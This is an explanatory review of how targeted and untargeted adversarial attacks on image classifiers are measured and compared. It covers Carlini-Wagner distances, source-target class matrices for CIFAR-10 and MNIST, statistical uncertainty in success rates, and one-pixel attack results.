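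The best-case mean of 0.17 understates the distance for correctly classified images, because the network was only 80% accurate. An image that the network already misclassifies counts as a best-case success without any change, so the best-case distance is zero for 20% of images, as Carlini and Wagner point out. If the other 800 or so of the 1,000 images account for the whole total, their mean distance is about 0.17 / 0.8 = 0.21.

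The zeros hardly affect the other two columns. For a misclassified image, a random target matches the existing wrong label one time in nine, so only about 2% of average-case attempts need no change to the image. The worst-case distance is never zero, because at least one of the eight other targets needs some change. With 0.21 as the base, a random target requires about 1.6 times the distance of the easiest one, and the hardest requires about 2.4 times. These ratios are estimates that assume the first 1,000 images are typical of the test set and that the average and worst-case distances are about the same for correctly classified images as for all images.

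The network was 99.5% accurate on MNIST, so the correction there is negligible. The three mean L2 distances were 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60, giving ratios of 1.3 and 1.9. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by using only images that the network classified correctly. The mean L2 distance was 0.32 for an untargeted attack, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the least likely class, giving ratios of 3 and 7. With 1,000 classes, an image is more likely to have one wrong class very near it and another very far away, so the spread should be wider, although the images and networks also differ.

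Taking the best or worst of nine targets is enough to produce most of the contrast in the fast gradient sign results, even if no image is especially easy or hard to attack. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest ε that worked, with no upper limit, and a random target was still reachable only about half the time. If each of the nine targets independently had a 51% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 99.8% of images and all nine would succeed for 0.2%, close to the measured 99% and 1%.

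The mean distances in that row should also be read with care, because they cover only the successful attempts. The worst-case figure of 0.34 comes from about ten of the 1,000 images and is more than ten times the usual budget.

A comparison between two networks has to use the same rule for choosing the target class. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the L2 attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained with defensive distillation, the mean perturbation rose to 0.36 in the best case, 0.60 in the average case and 0.92 in the worst case, each about twice what the ordinary network needed. But someone who compared the best case for the distilled network (0.36) with the worst case for the ordinary one (0.51) would conclude that distillation had made the network easier to attack.

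### Why the untargeted distance is the smallest of the nine

DeepFool has no target, yet Carlini and Wagner list it in their best-case column. The reason is that an exact untargeted attack and an exact best-case attack find the same distance. Let D_t(x) be the smallest perturbation norm that makes the network label image x as t, and let D(x) be the smallest norm that produces any label other than the true class y. Then

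D(x) = min over t ≠ y of D_t(x)

D(x) equals the smallest of the nine values D_t(x). Every successful targeted perturbation gives the image a wrong label, so it is also a successful untargeted perturbation, and D(x) cannot be larger than any D_t(x). The smallest untargeted perturbation gives the image some wrong label t, so it is also a successful targeted attack with target t, and D(x) cannot be smaller than that D_t(x).

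By the same reasoning, a successful untargeted perturbation exists within a fixed budget ε if and only if a successful targeted perturbation exists within ε for at least one target class.

To compute the mean untargeted distance, the minimum over target classes has to be taken for each image before averaging. Suppose dog and ship are the only possible targets, and one cat is 0.3 from dog and 0.6 from ship, while another is 0.6 from dog and 0.3 from ship. Each fixed target has a mean distance of 0.45, but the untargeted mean is 0.3. The untargeted mean can never exceed the mean for the easiest fixed target, and it is usually smaller because different images have different nearest classes.

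Real attacks don't find exact minima, so measured results can violate the identity. Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a more efficient, and often less accurate, way of running all nine targeted attacks and keeping the closest result. On their network, DeepFool's mean distance is 0.85, five times the 0.17 they get from the best of nine runs of their own attack. The true minimum is the same for both, so the gap comes from DeepFool's poorer search.

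Carlini and Wagner's attack does not always find the smallest perturbation either. In the L-infinity norm, its best-case mean distance was 0.0092, while a simple repeated version of the fast gradient sign method reached 0.0078. The distances found by such attacks are therefore upper bounds on the true minimum distances.

The worst-case figure is the most vulnerable of the three to a poor attack. It is the largest distance from the nine runs, so if one run goes badly and returns a distance that is far too large, the error carries into the worst case but not into the best case, which is the smallest distance. A very large worst-case figure may therefore reflect a failed search as much as a distant target class.

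### Is a targeted attack stronger or weaker?

Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful than targeted attacks", but Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, say targeted attacks are "much weaker than non-targeted". Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, noticed the conflict, ran both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 and agreed with the competition paper.

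Most of the dispute disappears once the different meanings of "stronger" are separated:

| Meaning of "stronger" | Stronger attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| has the harder goal | targeted | only one of the nine wrong labels counts |
| is the more capable method | targeted | nine runs also give an untargeted result |
| does more damage in a single run | untargeted | any wrong label counts |

Carlini and Wagner discuss capability, while the competition paper and Lindqvist discuss damage, measured as a success rate or a fall in accuracy. By the identity above, an ideal untargeted attack does at least as much damage as an ideal attack towards any single target with the same budget. A targeted attack can therefore have a harder goal and be the more capable method, yet lower accuracy less than an untargeted one.

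The competition's conditions were also especially hard on targeted attacks. Teams submitted programs that had to fool ImageNet classifiers they had never seen and could not query, with budgets between 4/255 and 16/255. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The best untargeted attack caused an error in 78% of cases on average, and the best targeted attack, from the same team, reached its target in 40%.

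An attacker who cannot see a network has to build the perturbation on other networks and hope that it transfers. An untargeted attack succeeds if the unseen network makes any mistake, but a targeted attack needs it to make the same mistake as the attacker's own network. The winning team saw no transfer in its targeted attacks, so its entry attacked several commonly used networks directly. Cai and colleagues cite transfer success rates of up to 87.9% for untargeted attacks with that team's method, and up to about 20% for targeted attacks. A white-box attacker on CIFAR-10 doesn't need transfer, and Carlini and Wagner's attack reached every target on every image.

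Lindqvist's further claim that the competition found even worst-case targeted attacks to be much weaker misreads the paper. The paper's "worst score" for an attack is its success rate against the defence that resisted it best, not its success rate on the hardest target class. By that measure every targeted attack scored zero, while the highest score for an untargeted attack was 34%.

Lindqvist's experiment used a CIFAR-10 network with 84.3% accuracy on unaltered images. An untargeted Carlini and Wagner L2 attack reduced accuracy to 8.5%, while the targeted version, with random targets, reduced it only to 84.0%. With projected gradient descent at a budget of 8, accuracy was 10.9% after the untargeted attack and 44.9% after the targeted one.

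The targeted runs almost entirely failed. A random target is never the true class, so an attack that always reached its target would have reduced accuracy to zero. Accuracy was 84.0%, so at most 16% of the images ended up with their target label, and 15.7% had been misclassified before the attack began. This doesn't show that targeted attacks are weak in general, because Carlini and Wagner used the same type of attack on a network of similar accuracy and reached random targets for all of their images.

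A fault in the set-up is a likelier explanation than a general weakness of targeted attacks. In a high-confidence version of the targeted attack, accuracy rose to 85.7%, above its level without any attack. One guess is that the software treated each random label as the class to move away from instead of the class to reach. Most images would then need little or no change, and a few misclassified ones might move to the correct label.

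A targeted attack can greatly reduce accuracy, even when the target class should be hard to reach. In 2016 experiments on ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues perturbed images towards the least likely class, and the model misclassified most of them even at relatively small perturbation budgets.

### Does a target cost less in larger images?

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the added difficulty of a targeted attack might be different for larger images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this in June 2026 by shrinking the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used three datasets other than CIFAR-10. VegSeed has 15 classes of vegetable seed, Food-30 has 30 kinds of food, and ResynthDB has images from 10 AI image generators, with each generator as a class.

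They trained 16 models for each dataset and size, combining each of four network designs with either no defence or one of three defences. For each model, they used an iterative gradient attack to find the smallest perturbation that succeeded on each image, and then found the perturbation size that was enough for 90% of images. They measured perturbation size by mean squared error, the average squared change in colour values. They used the untargeted results to identify the most robust model for each dataset and size, then ran targeted attacks on that model towards every class.

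The table gives the targeted error divided by the untargeted error for those models. "Hardest target" here means the most difficult target class for the whole dataset, whereas Carlini and Wagner use the hardest target for each image.

| Dataset and target | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average target | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed, hardest target | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
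| Food-30, average target | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30, hardest target | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB, average target | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB, hardest target | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

Because the errors are squared, these ratios are larger than the corresponding ratios of L2 distance. A ratio of 3.82 corresponds to about 1.95 times the L2 distance, and 2.25 corresponds to 1.5 times. The increase in L2 distance for an average target is therefore similar in scale to the 1.6 times estimated from Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 results, although the networks, attacks and summary measures differ.

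For VegSeed, the ratio falls from 3.82 to 2.25 as image resolution increases, and for Food-30 it falls at every step. For ResynthDB, it drops at first and then rises to 3.90, above its starting value. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the irregular values to numerical fluctuation, since the perturbations at the highest resolutions are extremely small.

A change of model may also be part of the explanation. The most robust ResynthDB model was an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels and an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 256. At 400 pixels it was a model that compresses the image and resizes it to 224 pixels before classifying, so the ratio there reflects a different network and defence as well as a larger image. VegSeed's network also changes once, between 64 and 128 pixels. Food-30 is the cleanest of the three comparisons because it keeps the same network design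 and defence throughout, and it supports a modest decline in the average ratio.

The absolute difference between the targeted and untargeted errors is less ambiguous. For an average target, it shrank with every increase in image size on all three datasets, partly because both errors became much smaller. For the hardest target, it also shrank at every step except from 256 to 400 pixels on ResynthDB, where it rose slightly.

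Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove a theorem that predicts a vanishing extra cost. Treat each image as a point in a cube with n dimensions, one for each colour value, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The network assigns every class a share of the cube's volume that is at least V₀, and V₀ stays the same as n grows.
- The probability density of images in the source class never exceeds some finite number U.

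Choose any mean squared error γ. Then, with probability at least 1 − U · e^(−πnγ), an image from the source class either already has the target label or can be given it by a perturbation whose mean squared error is at most

γ · (1 + 2 · √( ln(1/V₀) / (πnγ) ))²

As n grows, the fraction under the square root shrinks towards zero and the expression approaches γ, the error in the corresponding untargeted result. This happens because, in a cube with very many dimensions, almost all of the volume lies close to any region that fills at least half of it. A single target class usually fills less than half, so the attacker has to travel a little farther, but the extra distance depends only on V₀. The original distance grows with the square root of n, so the extra distance becomes small by comparison.

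The bound is loose for images as small as CIFAR-10's. Suppose each of the ten classes fills a tenth of the cube. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values, the bound allows a targeted error 3.9 times as large as the error from shifting every colour value by 8/255. With 480,000 values, as in a 400 by 400 pixel colour image, the factor is about 1.16.

The larger difficulty is the assumption about density, because the theorem is informative for growing images only if U does not grow too fast with n. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked their own datasets by adding altered copies of the images to have enough points, then fitting a box around each class. The box had a volume of about e^(−λn). For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 pixels, so the images occupied a rapidly shrinking part of the cube.

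If all the images of a class lie in a box of volume e^(−λn), their density must reach at least e^(λn) somewhere inside it. Substituting this value for U makes the theorem's minimum probability 1 − e^(n(λ − πγ)). With λ at 0.80, this is positive only if γ is greater than about 0.25, a typical change of half the full colour range. The errors in the experiments were mostly between a millionth and a ten-thousandth. For perturbations that small, the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

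Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues acknowledge that real images violate the assumption. The measurements on Food-30 therefore need another explanation, which could lie in high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of the networks.

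## How is a ten-by-ten matrix of source and target classes built and read?

A source-target matrix has one row for each source class and one column for each target class, which makes 100 cells for CIFAR-10. The ten diagonal cells pair a class with itself, and the other 90 hold attack results. The format goes back to Papernot and colleagues, who used it for MNIST, which also has ten classes.

### The first source-target tables

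The attack by Papernot and colleagues changes few pixels, but turns each of those fully white. At every step it computes how the network's ten outputs respond to each pixel, and uses this to build a table of pixel scores called an adversarial saliency map. It then whitens the pair of pixels whose brightening would most raise the target's output while lowering the sum of the other nine, and repeats until the network outputs the target.

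They first took one image of each digit and attacked it towards each of the other nine, with no limit on the number of pixels changed. All 90 attempts succeeded. They displayed the results in a ten-by-ten grid with the originals on the diagonal. The picture in row i and column j started as digit i, and the model classified it as j after the attack.

For a numerical version, Papernot and colleagues tried to get each of 10,000 test images classified as each of the nine wrong digits, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels per attempt. Of the 90,000 attempts, 97.05% succeeded. They put the results for each source-target pair into two matrices, one of success rates and one of the average share of pixels changed in successful attempts. The rows show that 1, 7 and 9 were easy source digits, while 0, 2 and 8 were hard. The columns show that 1 and 7 were very hard target digits, while 0, 8 and 9 were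 easy.

The attack could therefore easily get a 1 classified as another digit, but it had difficulty getting other digits classified as a 1. This is likely because it could only add white to a white digit on a black background. Extra strokes can turn a 1 into an 8, but they cannot erase the loops of an 8 to make a 1. The pattern in a matrix depends on both the classes and the changes the attack can make.

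Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the attacks. For the difficult pairs, the attack had to change more pixels before the network stopped assigning the image to its source class, but the number of further pixels needed to reach the target class was similar for all pairs. They link the difference in the first stage to the network's greater confidence in some source classes.

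### Hardness and adversarial distance

A success rate and an average distortion can point in different directions, so Papernot and colleagues combined them into one number for each pair, the hardness of target t from source s:

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

Here τ is the success rate and ε is the average distortion at that success rate. In practice they ran 9,000 attempts at each of nine limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, and added up the area under the resulting points:

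H(s, t) ≈ Σ (τ_(k+1) − τ_k) · (ε_(k+1) + ε_k) / 2

This formula can make a pair look easy when the attack rarely succeeds on it. As an example with invented figures, suppose two pairs are each tested at three limits, with average distortions of 2%, 3% and 4%. If cat to dog succeeds 20%, 60% and 100% of the time, its hardness is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2.4. If cat to truck succeeds 2%, 6% and 10% of the time, its hardness is 0.24. Cat to truck looks ten times easier, although it nearly always fails, because the sum covers only the success rates that the attack reached. The measure ranks pairs sensibly when all of them get close to 100%, as most did on MNIST, but it would mislead for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a small budget.

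Hardness is also expensive, since it requires many attacks. Papernot and colleagues therefore proposed a prediction that needs only the saliency map of the original image X, which they called the adversarial distance:

A(X, t) = 1 − (share of pixels with a positive saliency score for t)

A value near 1 means that few pixels would help, so the attack is likely to be difficult. They averaged this distance over 1,000 images, counting pairs of pixels instead of single ones, and judged that the resulting matrix closely matched the hardness matrix. They also suggested using the smallest value over all images and targets as a robustness score for the whole network. But the adversarial distance counts useful pixels without weighing how much each one helps, and it uses only the network's response at the original image. It is useful for choosing which cells to examine first, but the attacks still have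 to be run.

### Image grids for CIFAR-10

Carlini and Wagner applied the picture format to CIFAR-10, making one grid for each of the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. For each grid, they attacked the first image of each class in the dataset towards each of the other nine classes. Always using the first image prevents an experimenter from picking flattering examples.

Each cell of such a grid still shows only one image. A successful attack in the cat-to-ship cell means that at least one cat image can be altered so that the model classifies it as a ship, but the share of cat images for which this is possible remains unknown. A minimum-distance attack with no upper limit on perturbation size may also succeed in every cell. The pairs then differ only in the size of their perturbations, which can be too small to see in print.

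### Building a numerical matrix

To measure how often or how easily each pair succeeds, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the model, the attack with all its settings, the norm and the budget.
2. Run the model on the unaltered test images and discard the ones it misclassifies.
3. Draw the same number of the remaining images from each class.
4. Attack every image towards each of the nine wrong classes.
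5. For each attempt, save the final label, the size of the perturbation and the cost in steps, queries or seconds.
6. Group the attempts by source and target class, and compute one figure for each pair.

If misclassified images are discarded before sampling, the same number of correctly classified images can be drawn from each class. The class the model recognises least well limits that number, so if the model recognises only 700 of the 1,000 cats, no class can contribute more than 700 images. When an attack fails to turn a cat into a ship, the saved final label shows whether the model still predicts cat or has switched to another class, such as dog.

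A comparison of two matrices should use the same images for both. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested attacks with and without a cap on the change to any single colour value, and measured every version on the same correctly classified images. A cap cannot help an ideal attacker, yet one attack on an ImageNet network succeeded more often with a cap (67.25%) than without (63.50%), because the capped version happened to search better. Each cell of a source-target matrix is likewise the result of one program with one set of settings, and a better search could raise it.

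Some tables look like source-target matrices but hold different quantities. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes a CIFAR-10 matrix produced by editing filters inside the network rather than changing the images. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) tabulates attack sizes for pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, but each entry comes from a separate classifier that distinguishes only those two classes. Such a table has 45 entries, one per pair, and doesn't distinguish source from target. A ten-class model can also assign an image to a third class as the attack moves it toward the target, which a two-class model cannot do.

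### The diagonal, the rows and the columns

Here is a small matrix of invented targeted success rates for three classes:

| Source class | to cat | to dog | to ship | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | – | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| dog | 70% | – | 20% | 45% |
| ship | 25% | 15% | – | 20% |
| Column average | 47.5% | 47.5% | 25% | 40% |

The diagonal should stay blank, because an attack from cat to cat has no meaning. If software fills it with zeros, averaging a row over all ten cells instead of the nine off-diagonal ones turns an average of 50% into 45%. Filling it with 100%, because the model already outputs the right class, would turn the same average into 55%.

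A row average measures how easily an attacker can move images of the row's class to a randomly chosen wrong class. A column average measures how easily images of other classes reach the column's class. In the example, cat is the easiest class to leave, while ship is hard both to leave and to reach.

With ideal attacks, the untargeted success rate for a source class is at least as high as the largest cell in its row, because every image that reaches that target class has been fooled, and no higher than the sum of the cells. The row average can therefore understate it. For ship, the average is 20%, but the untargeted rate lies between 25% and 40%. The exact figure depends on how many of the ships that can become cats can also become dogs, so calculating it requires the results for individual images.

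Some papers report only the columns, giving success rates by target class without splitting them by source. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) does this for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, its attack reached the class "road" 26.5% of the time against one VGG network and 93.1% against a vision transformer, so how easily an attacker can reach a class evidently depends on the network too.

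### Three definitions of risk

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give formulas that correspond to a cell, a column average and the average of the whole matrix. For a model f with m classes and a budget ε, they are:

- one pair: Risk(i → j) = probability that an image x of class i has some x′ within distance ε for which f(x′) = j
- one target: Risk(j) = 1/(m − 1) · Σ Risk(i → j), summed over all i ≠ j
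- all pairs: Risk = 1/(m(m − 1)) · Σ Σ Risk(i → j), summed over all i ≠ j

For CIFAR-10, m is 10, so the second formula averages nine numbers and the third averages 90. All three formulas depend on whether a suitable x′ exists. A real attack can fail to find an x′ that exists, so its success rate can underestimate the risk.

The formulas give each class equal weight, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the success rate for a target by pooling all the eligible images. Two of the ten generators in their dataset of AI-generated pictures supply about half of the images. When the target is one of the other eight, those two account for about 53% of the pooled images but 22% of the weight in the formulas. Drawing equal numbers per class, as in the procedure above, removes most of this difference.

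### Which images belong in the denominator

For a target class j, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues admit only images that neither belong to class j nor already have the label j:

N_j = { x : true class of x ≠ j and f(x) ≠ j }

The targeted success rate for j is the share of the N_j images that the attack causes the model to classify as j. When the target is dog, N_j includes a cat image that the model already mistakes for a frog. For untargeted attacks, the same paper uses only correctly classified images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) instead divides the number of targeted successes by the number of images in the whole dataset.

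The success rate depends on which images are counted. Suppose a model correctly labels 850 of 1,000 cat images, labels 100 as dogs and gives other wrong labels to the remaining 50. An attack targeting the dog class succeeds on 425 of the 850 and 35 of the 50, and the 100 already labelled as dogs keep that label.

| Cats in the denominator | Labelled dog after the attack | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
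| all | 560 | 1,000 | 56.0% |
| not already labelled dog | 460 | 900 | 51.1% |
| correctly classified | 425 | 850 | 50.0% |

The gap is largest relative to the rate when the attack is weak. An attack that did nothing would score 10% with all cats in the denominator and 0% under the other two rules.

### Counts, rates and distances

Su et al. and *One-Index Vector Quantization Based Adversarial Attack on Image Classification* (2024) fill their CIFAR-10 matrices with raw counts of the images that moved from one class to another. Counts and rates show the same pattern only if every class contributes the same number of images. If 90 of 600 eligible cats and 90 of 950 eligible ships reach a target class, the counts are equal, but the rates are 15% and 9.5%.

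A success rate at a fixed budget is of little use for comparing class pairs when most cells are near 0% or 100%. For Carlini and Wagner's undefended network, nearly every cell would probably be near 100% at the usual budget of 8/255, while minimum distances would still distinguish the pairs.

The median is the better summary of those distances. Failed attempts count as farther away than any success, so the median remains usable as long as more than half of the attempts succeed. A mean requires a number for each failure, and leaving the failures out makes difficult pairs look easy. Suppose five cat images reach dog at distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, but only two of them reach truck, at 0.2 and 0.3. The mean over successes is 0.4 for dog and 0.25 for truck, which makes truck look like the easier target. The median is 0.4 for dog, and for truck it lies beyond the range of the search.

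Distances also tend to be skewed. In the two-class experiments described above, the standard deviation is often close to the mean, and for one pair both are 0.10 in the L-infinity norm. Since distances cannot be negative, a spread that wide implies that some images have much larger distances than the rest, which raises the mean.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues computed two kinds of full matrix, one showing the success rate at a fixed distortion and the other showing the distortion needed for a fixed success rate. They omitted the matrices for lack of space, but report that no source-target pair was practically unattainable.

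### The confusion matrix of an untargeted attack

The results of an untargeted attack can also fill a ten-by-ten table, with the true class in the rows and the label after the attack in the columns. Each image appears in only one cell, so each row adds to 100%. In a targeted matrix, attacks on the same image can succeed for all nine target classes, so a row can add to as much as 900%.

The cat from earlier is 0.3 from dog, 0.6 from ship, 0.65 from deer and frog, and 0.7 from bird and horse. At a budget of 0.7, ideal targeted attacks succeed in all six cells. An untargeted attack puts the cat in only one cell, most likely dog, and adds nothing to the other five. If every cat were like this one, the untargeted cell for cat to ship would be empty, even though a targeted attack could make the model classify every cat as a ship.

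This happened on MNIST when Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, attacked each of 1,000 images towards all nine targets and counted only the target with the smallest perturbation. For one of their attacks, 14 of the 90 off-diagonal cells are 0.00, including the cell for 0 to 4. Yet their supplement shows a successful attack for every pair, including a 0 that the network labels 4. The nearest target also changed with the kind of perturbation. A 9 most often became a 7 (42%) when the attack could add and remove ink, but a 4 (63%) when it could only remove ink.

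In the untargeted table, the diagonal holds the share of each class that the model still labels correctly after the attack. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) uses the diagonal to measure the robustness of each class. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) presents one table of all predictions and another of only the successful attacks. The second table makes it easier to compare the wrong labels with each other, but it omits the images on which the attack failed.

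A table's name does not reliably show whether the experimenters chose the target class or only recorded the class the model assigned to each attacked image. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) uses "attack confusion matrix" for CIFAR-10 results from both untargeted and targeted attacks, so a reader has to check which kind of attack produced each table.

The two tables can nevertheless look alike. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) counted the successes of one-pixel attacks for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes on three networks and found no significant difference in pattern between the untargeted and targeted versions. One possible reason is that the attack is weak. If changing a single pixel can move an image into only one wrong class, both kinds of attack put it in the same cell.

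### How uncertain is one cell?

If an attack succeeds for a share p of the n images in a cell, the Wilson score interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95% range of

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

For a cell with a success rate of 30%, the result depends on the number of images per class as follows:

| Images per class | Attack runs for the whole matrix | 95% interval for the cell |
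|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 11% to 60% |
| 100 | 9,000 | 22% to 40% |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 27% to 33% |

Ten images per cell are too few to distinguish an easy source-target pair from a hard one. With 100 images, a success rate of 30% is clearly different from 60%, but not from 35%. A cell's confidence interval accounts only for variation in which images were sampled. Rerunning the attack with new random starting points, or retraining the network, can change the success rate further.

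*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), which examines models that compare satellite images, warns that a low attack success rate does not establish robustness if the class is rare or the model barely recognises it. The same concern applies to a CIFAR-10 class when the correct-classification rule excludes many of its images.

Row and column averages are more precise than single cells, but not equally so. With 100 images per class, a column average covers 900 attempts on 900 different images, while a row average covers 900 attempts on only 100 images, with nine attempts each. Some images are easy to push into any target class and others are hard to push into any, so the nine results for each image are not independent, and the row average is less certain than it would be with 900 independent attempts.

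The highest and lowest cells are the most likely to mislead, so a paper that names the "most vulnerable pair" from such a matrix may be reporting sampling noise. Suppose that all 90 pairs have the same true success rate, 30%, and that the cells are independent. With ten images per class, the chance that at least one cell shows 0% is 92%, and the chance that at least one shows 60% or more is 99%. With 100 images per class, the lowest and highest cells will typically be around 19% and 42%.

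One remedy is to widen the intervals so that all 90 hold at once with 95% confidence. With 100 images per class, the interval for a 30% cell then grows from 22–40% to about 17–47%. Another is to pick the extreme pair using half of the images and measure its rate again on the other half. If the pair was extreme only by chance, its rate will usually move back towards the average.

### What a paper has to report

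Another researcher can rebuild a matrix only if the paper supplies the following:

- the trained model itself, with its accuracy on each class before the attack
- the position in the dataset of every image used, and the rule for misclassified images
- the attack's loss function, number and size of steps, restarts, random seed and stopping rule
- the norm, the budget and the colour scale, and whether the attacked images were rounded to whole colour values
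- whether the experimenters chose the target or recorded the label after an untargeted attack
- the number of successes and the number of attempts in each cell
- for distances, whether the figure is a mean or a median and how it treats failed attempts

The stopping rule matters most for an untargeted table. An attack that stops at the first wrong label may get a cat image classified as a dog, while one that uses all its steps may get the same image classified as a frog.

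The cells should also appear as numbers. Papernot and colleagues printed their matrices in shades of grey, so readers can see that one pair is harder than another but cannot recover either rate. A file with one line per attempt, listing the image, target, final label and distance, is even better because it lets other researchers recompute every cell with a different denominator or a smaller budget.

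## Which CIFAR-10 class pairs are easiest to attack?

Pairs of similar animals, especially cat and dog, are usually among the easiest to attack, and pairs of one animal and one vehicle are among the hardest. Several experiments with different attacks and networks show this pattern, but their results are much less consistent on how individual pairs rank and which pairs are easier to attack in one direction than in the other.

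### The one-pixel attack

Su and colleagues counted successes for all 90 pairs with their one-pixel attack, which may give the chosen pixel any colour. It searches by differential evolution, a method that repeatedly recombines a population of candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Each candidate is a list of five numbers, which are the two coordinates of a pixel and its new red, green and blue values. To turn the cat image into a ship, the search runs as follows:

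1. Draw 400 candidates at random.
2. Make 400 new candidates, each by combining three randomly chosen members of the population.
3. Apply each new candidate to the cat image and read the network's probability for ship.
4. Compare each new candidate with the old one in the same position, and keep whichever gives ship the higher probability.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until ship's probability exceeds 50% or 100 rounds have passed.

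Each new candidate competes with only one old candidate, so the population stays varied and the search is less likely to settle early on a mediocre pixel.

Su and colleagues attacked three undefended networks: AllConv, Network in Network and VGG16. For each network, they drew 500 random images from the 300,000 in Kaggle's CIFAR-10 test set. Many images in that set are rotated, clipped, blurred or marked with stray pixels. They kept images that the network misclassified and used its predicted label as the source class. With nine target classes per image, they made 4,500 attempts on each network.

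| Network | Targeted success rate | Images that reached at least one wrong class | The same share if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 19.82% | 68.71% | 86% |
| Network in Network | 23.15% | 72.85% | 91% |
| VGG16 | 17.09% | 63.53% | 81% |

The last column is calculated by assuming that attempts on the same image succeed independently. For AllConv, where each attempt has a 19.82% chance of success, the share of images with at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.1982)⁹, or about 86%. The measured share is 17 points lower, so the successes cluster in the same images.

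Images must differ in how vulnerable they are, because differences between target classes cannot explain the gap. If some targets were easy for every image and others hard, with the same average, the share of images that could be moved to at least one wrong class would be even higher than 86%. On AllConv, 31% of images could not be moved to any wrong class, while the rest could be moved to 2.6 on average. One image of a dog could be moved to all nine.

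### Cat and dog, ship and airplane

Attacks changed the predicted class more often between some pairs than others. For example, the model often classified attacked cat images as dogs but rarely as automobiles. The matrices were also roughly symmetric, so between any two classes, about as many images moved in one direction as in the other.

Ship was an exception on Network in Network, where the attack moved many ship images into other classes but few other images into the ship class. Deer was an exception on AllConv. The three networks did not share these exceptions, so they are probably not a property of the ship or deer class itself. Su and colleagues concluded that an attacker would find them hard to exploit.

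Su and colleagues suggested that the asymmetry might come from the shape of the decision boundaries. The images that a network labels "ship" form a region in the space of possible images. If the region is long and thin, photographs of ships lie close to its edge and a small change moves them out, but images of other classes rarely land inside it. If the region is wide, photographs of ships can lie far from the edge and are hard to move out. Su and colleagues did not test this idea, since they did not measure the shapes of the regions or the distances to their edges.

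Uneven sampling is a simpler explanation, because the matrices hold raw counts. A random sample of 500 images can easily contain 60 of one class and 40 of another, which makes it look easier to move images out of the larger class. The samples and the networks' own labels also differed between networks, so exceptions of this kind would differ too.

### The repeat on the original test set

Su and colleagues' experiment on 300 correctly classified images, described earlier, repeated their Kaggle experiment on the original CIFAR-10 test set. Its targeted attacks used a smaller search, with 300 candidates and at most 50 rounds. On AllConv, the targeted success rate fell from 19.82% to 3.56%. They attribute the fall to the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on cleaner images. Leaving out misclassified images and shortening the search may also have contributed, although they judged the shorter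 search sufficient because successes on the Kaggle images had come early.

A rate of 3.56% means about 96 successes in 2,700 attempts, spread over 90 cells. If every pair were equally easy to attack, about 31 cells would have no successes and about two would have four or more, just by chance. The matrix is therefore too sparse to rank individual pairs. The VGG16 matrix, with 162 successes, still averages fewer than two per cell.

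Claims about direction need even more data. In the repeat, ships were very often misclassified as airplanes, but airplanes were rarely misclassified as ships. If two classes exchange four images in total and both directions are equally easy, all four will still go the same way one time in eight, and this can happen in any of the 45 pairs of classes. The ship-to-airplane result may be real, but confirming it would require a larger sample. The link between cat and dog has better support because it appeared on both sets of images and in both targeted and untargeted attacks.

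The repeat also included direct untargeted attacks on 500 images. In the Kaggle experiment, Su and colleagues had only inferred untargeted success from the nine targeted runs.

| Network | At least one of nine targeted runs succeeded (300 images) | A single untargeted run succeeded (500 images) |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 22.67% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 32.00% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 30.33% | 31.40% |

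With ideal attacks and the same images, the two columns would be equal. The largest difference is 3.2 points, well within sampling error for groups of this size. For this attack, one untargeted run fooled about as many images as nine targeted runs.

### Class-by-class robustness after adversarial training

At the usual budget of 8/255, differences between classes show up only after adversarial training. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured 0% robust accuracy for all ten classes on a normally trained network. On an adversarially trained network of the same type, they measured 67% for automobiles and 17% for cats.

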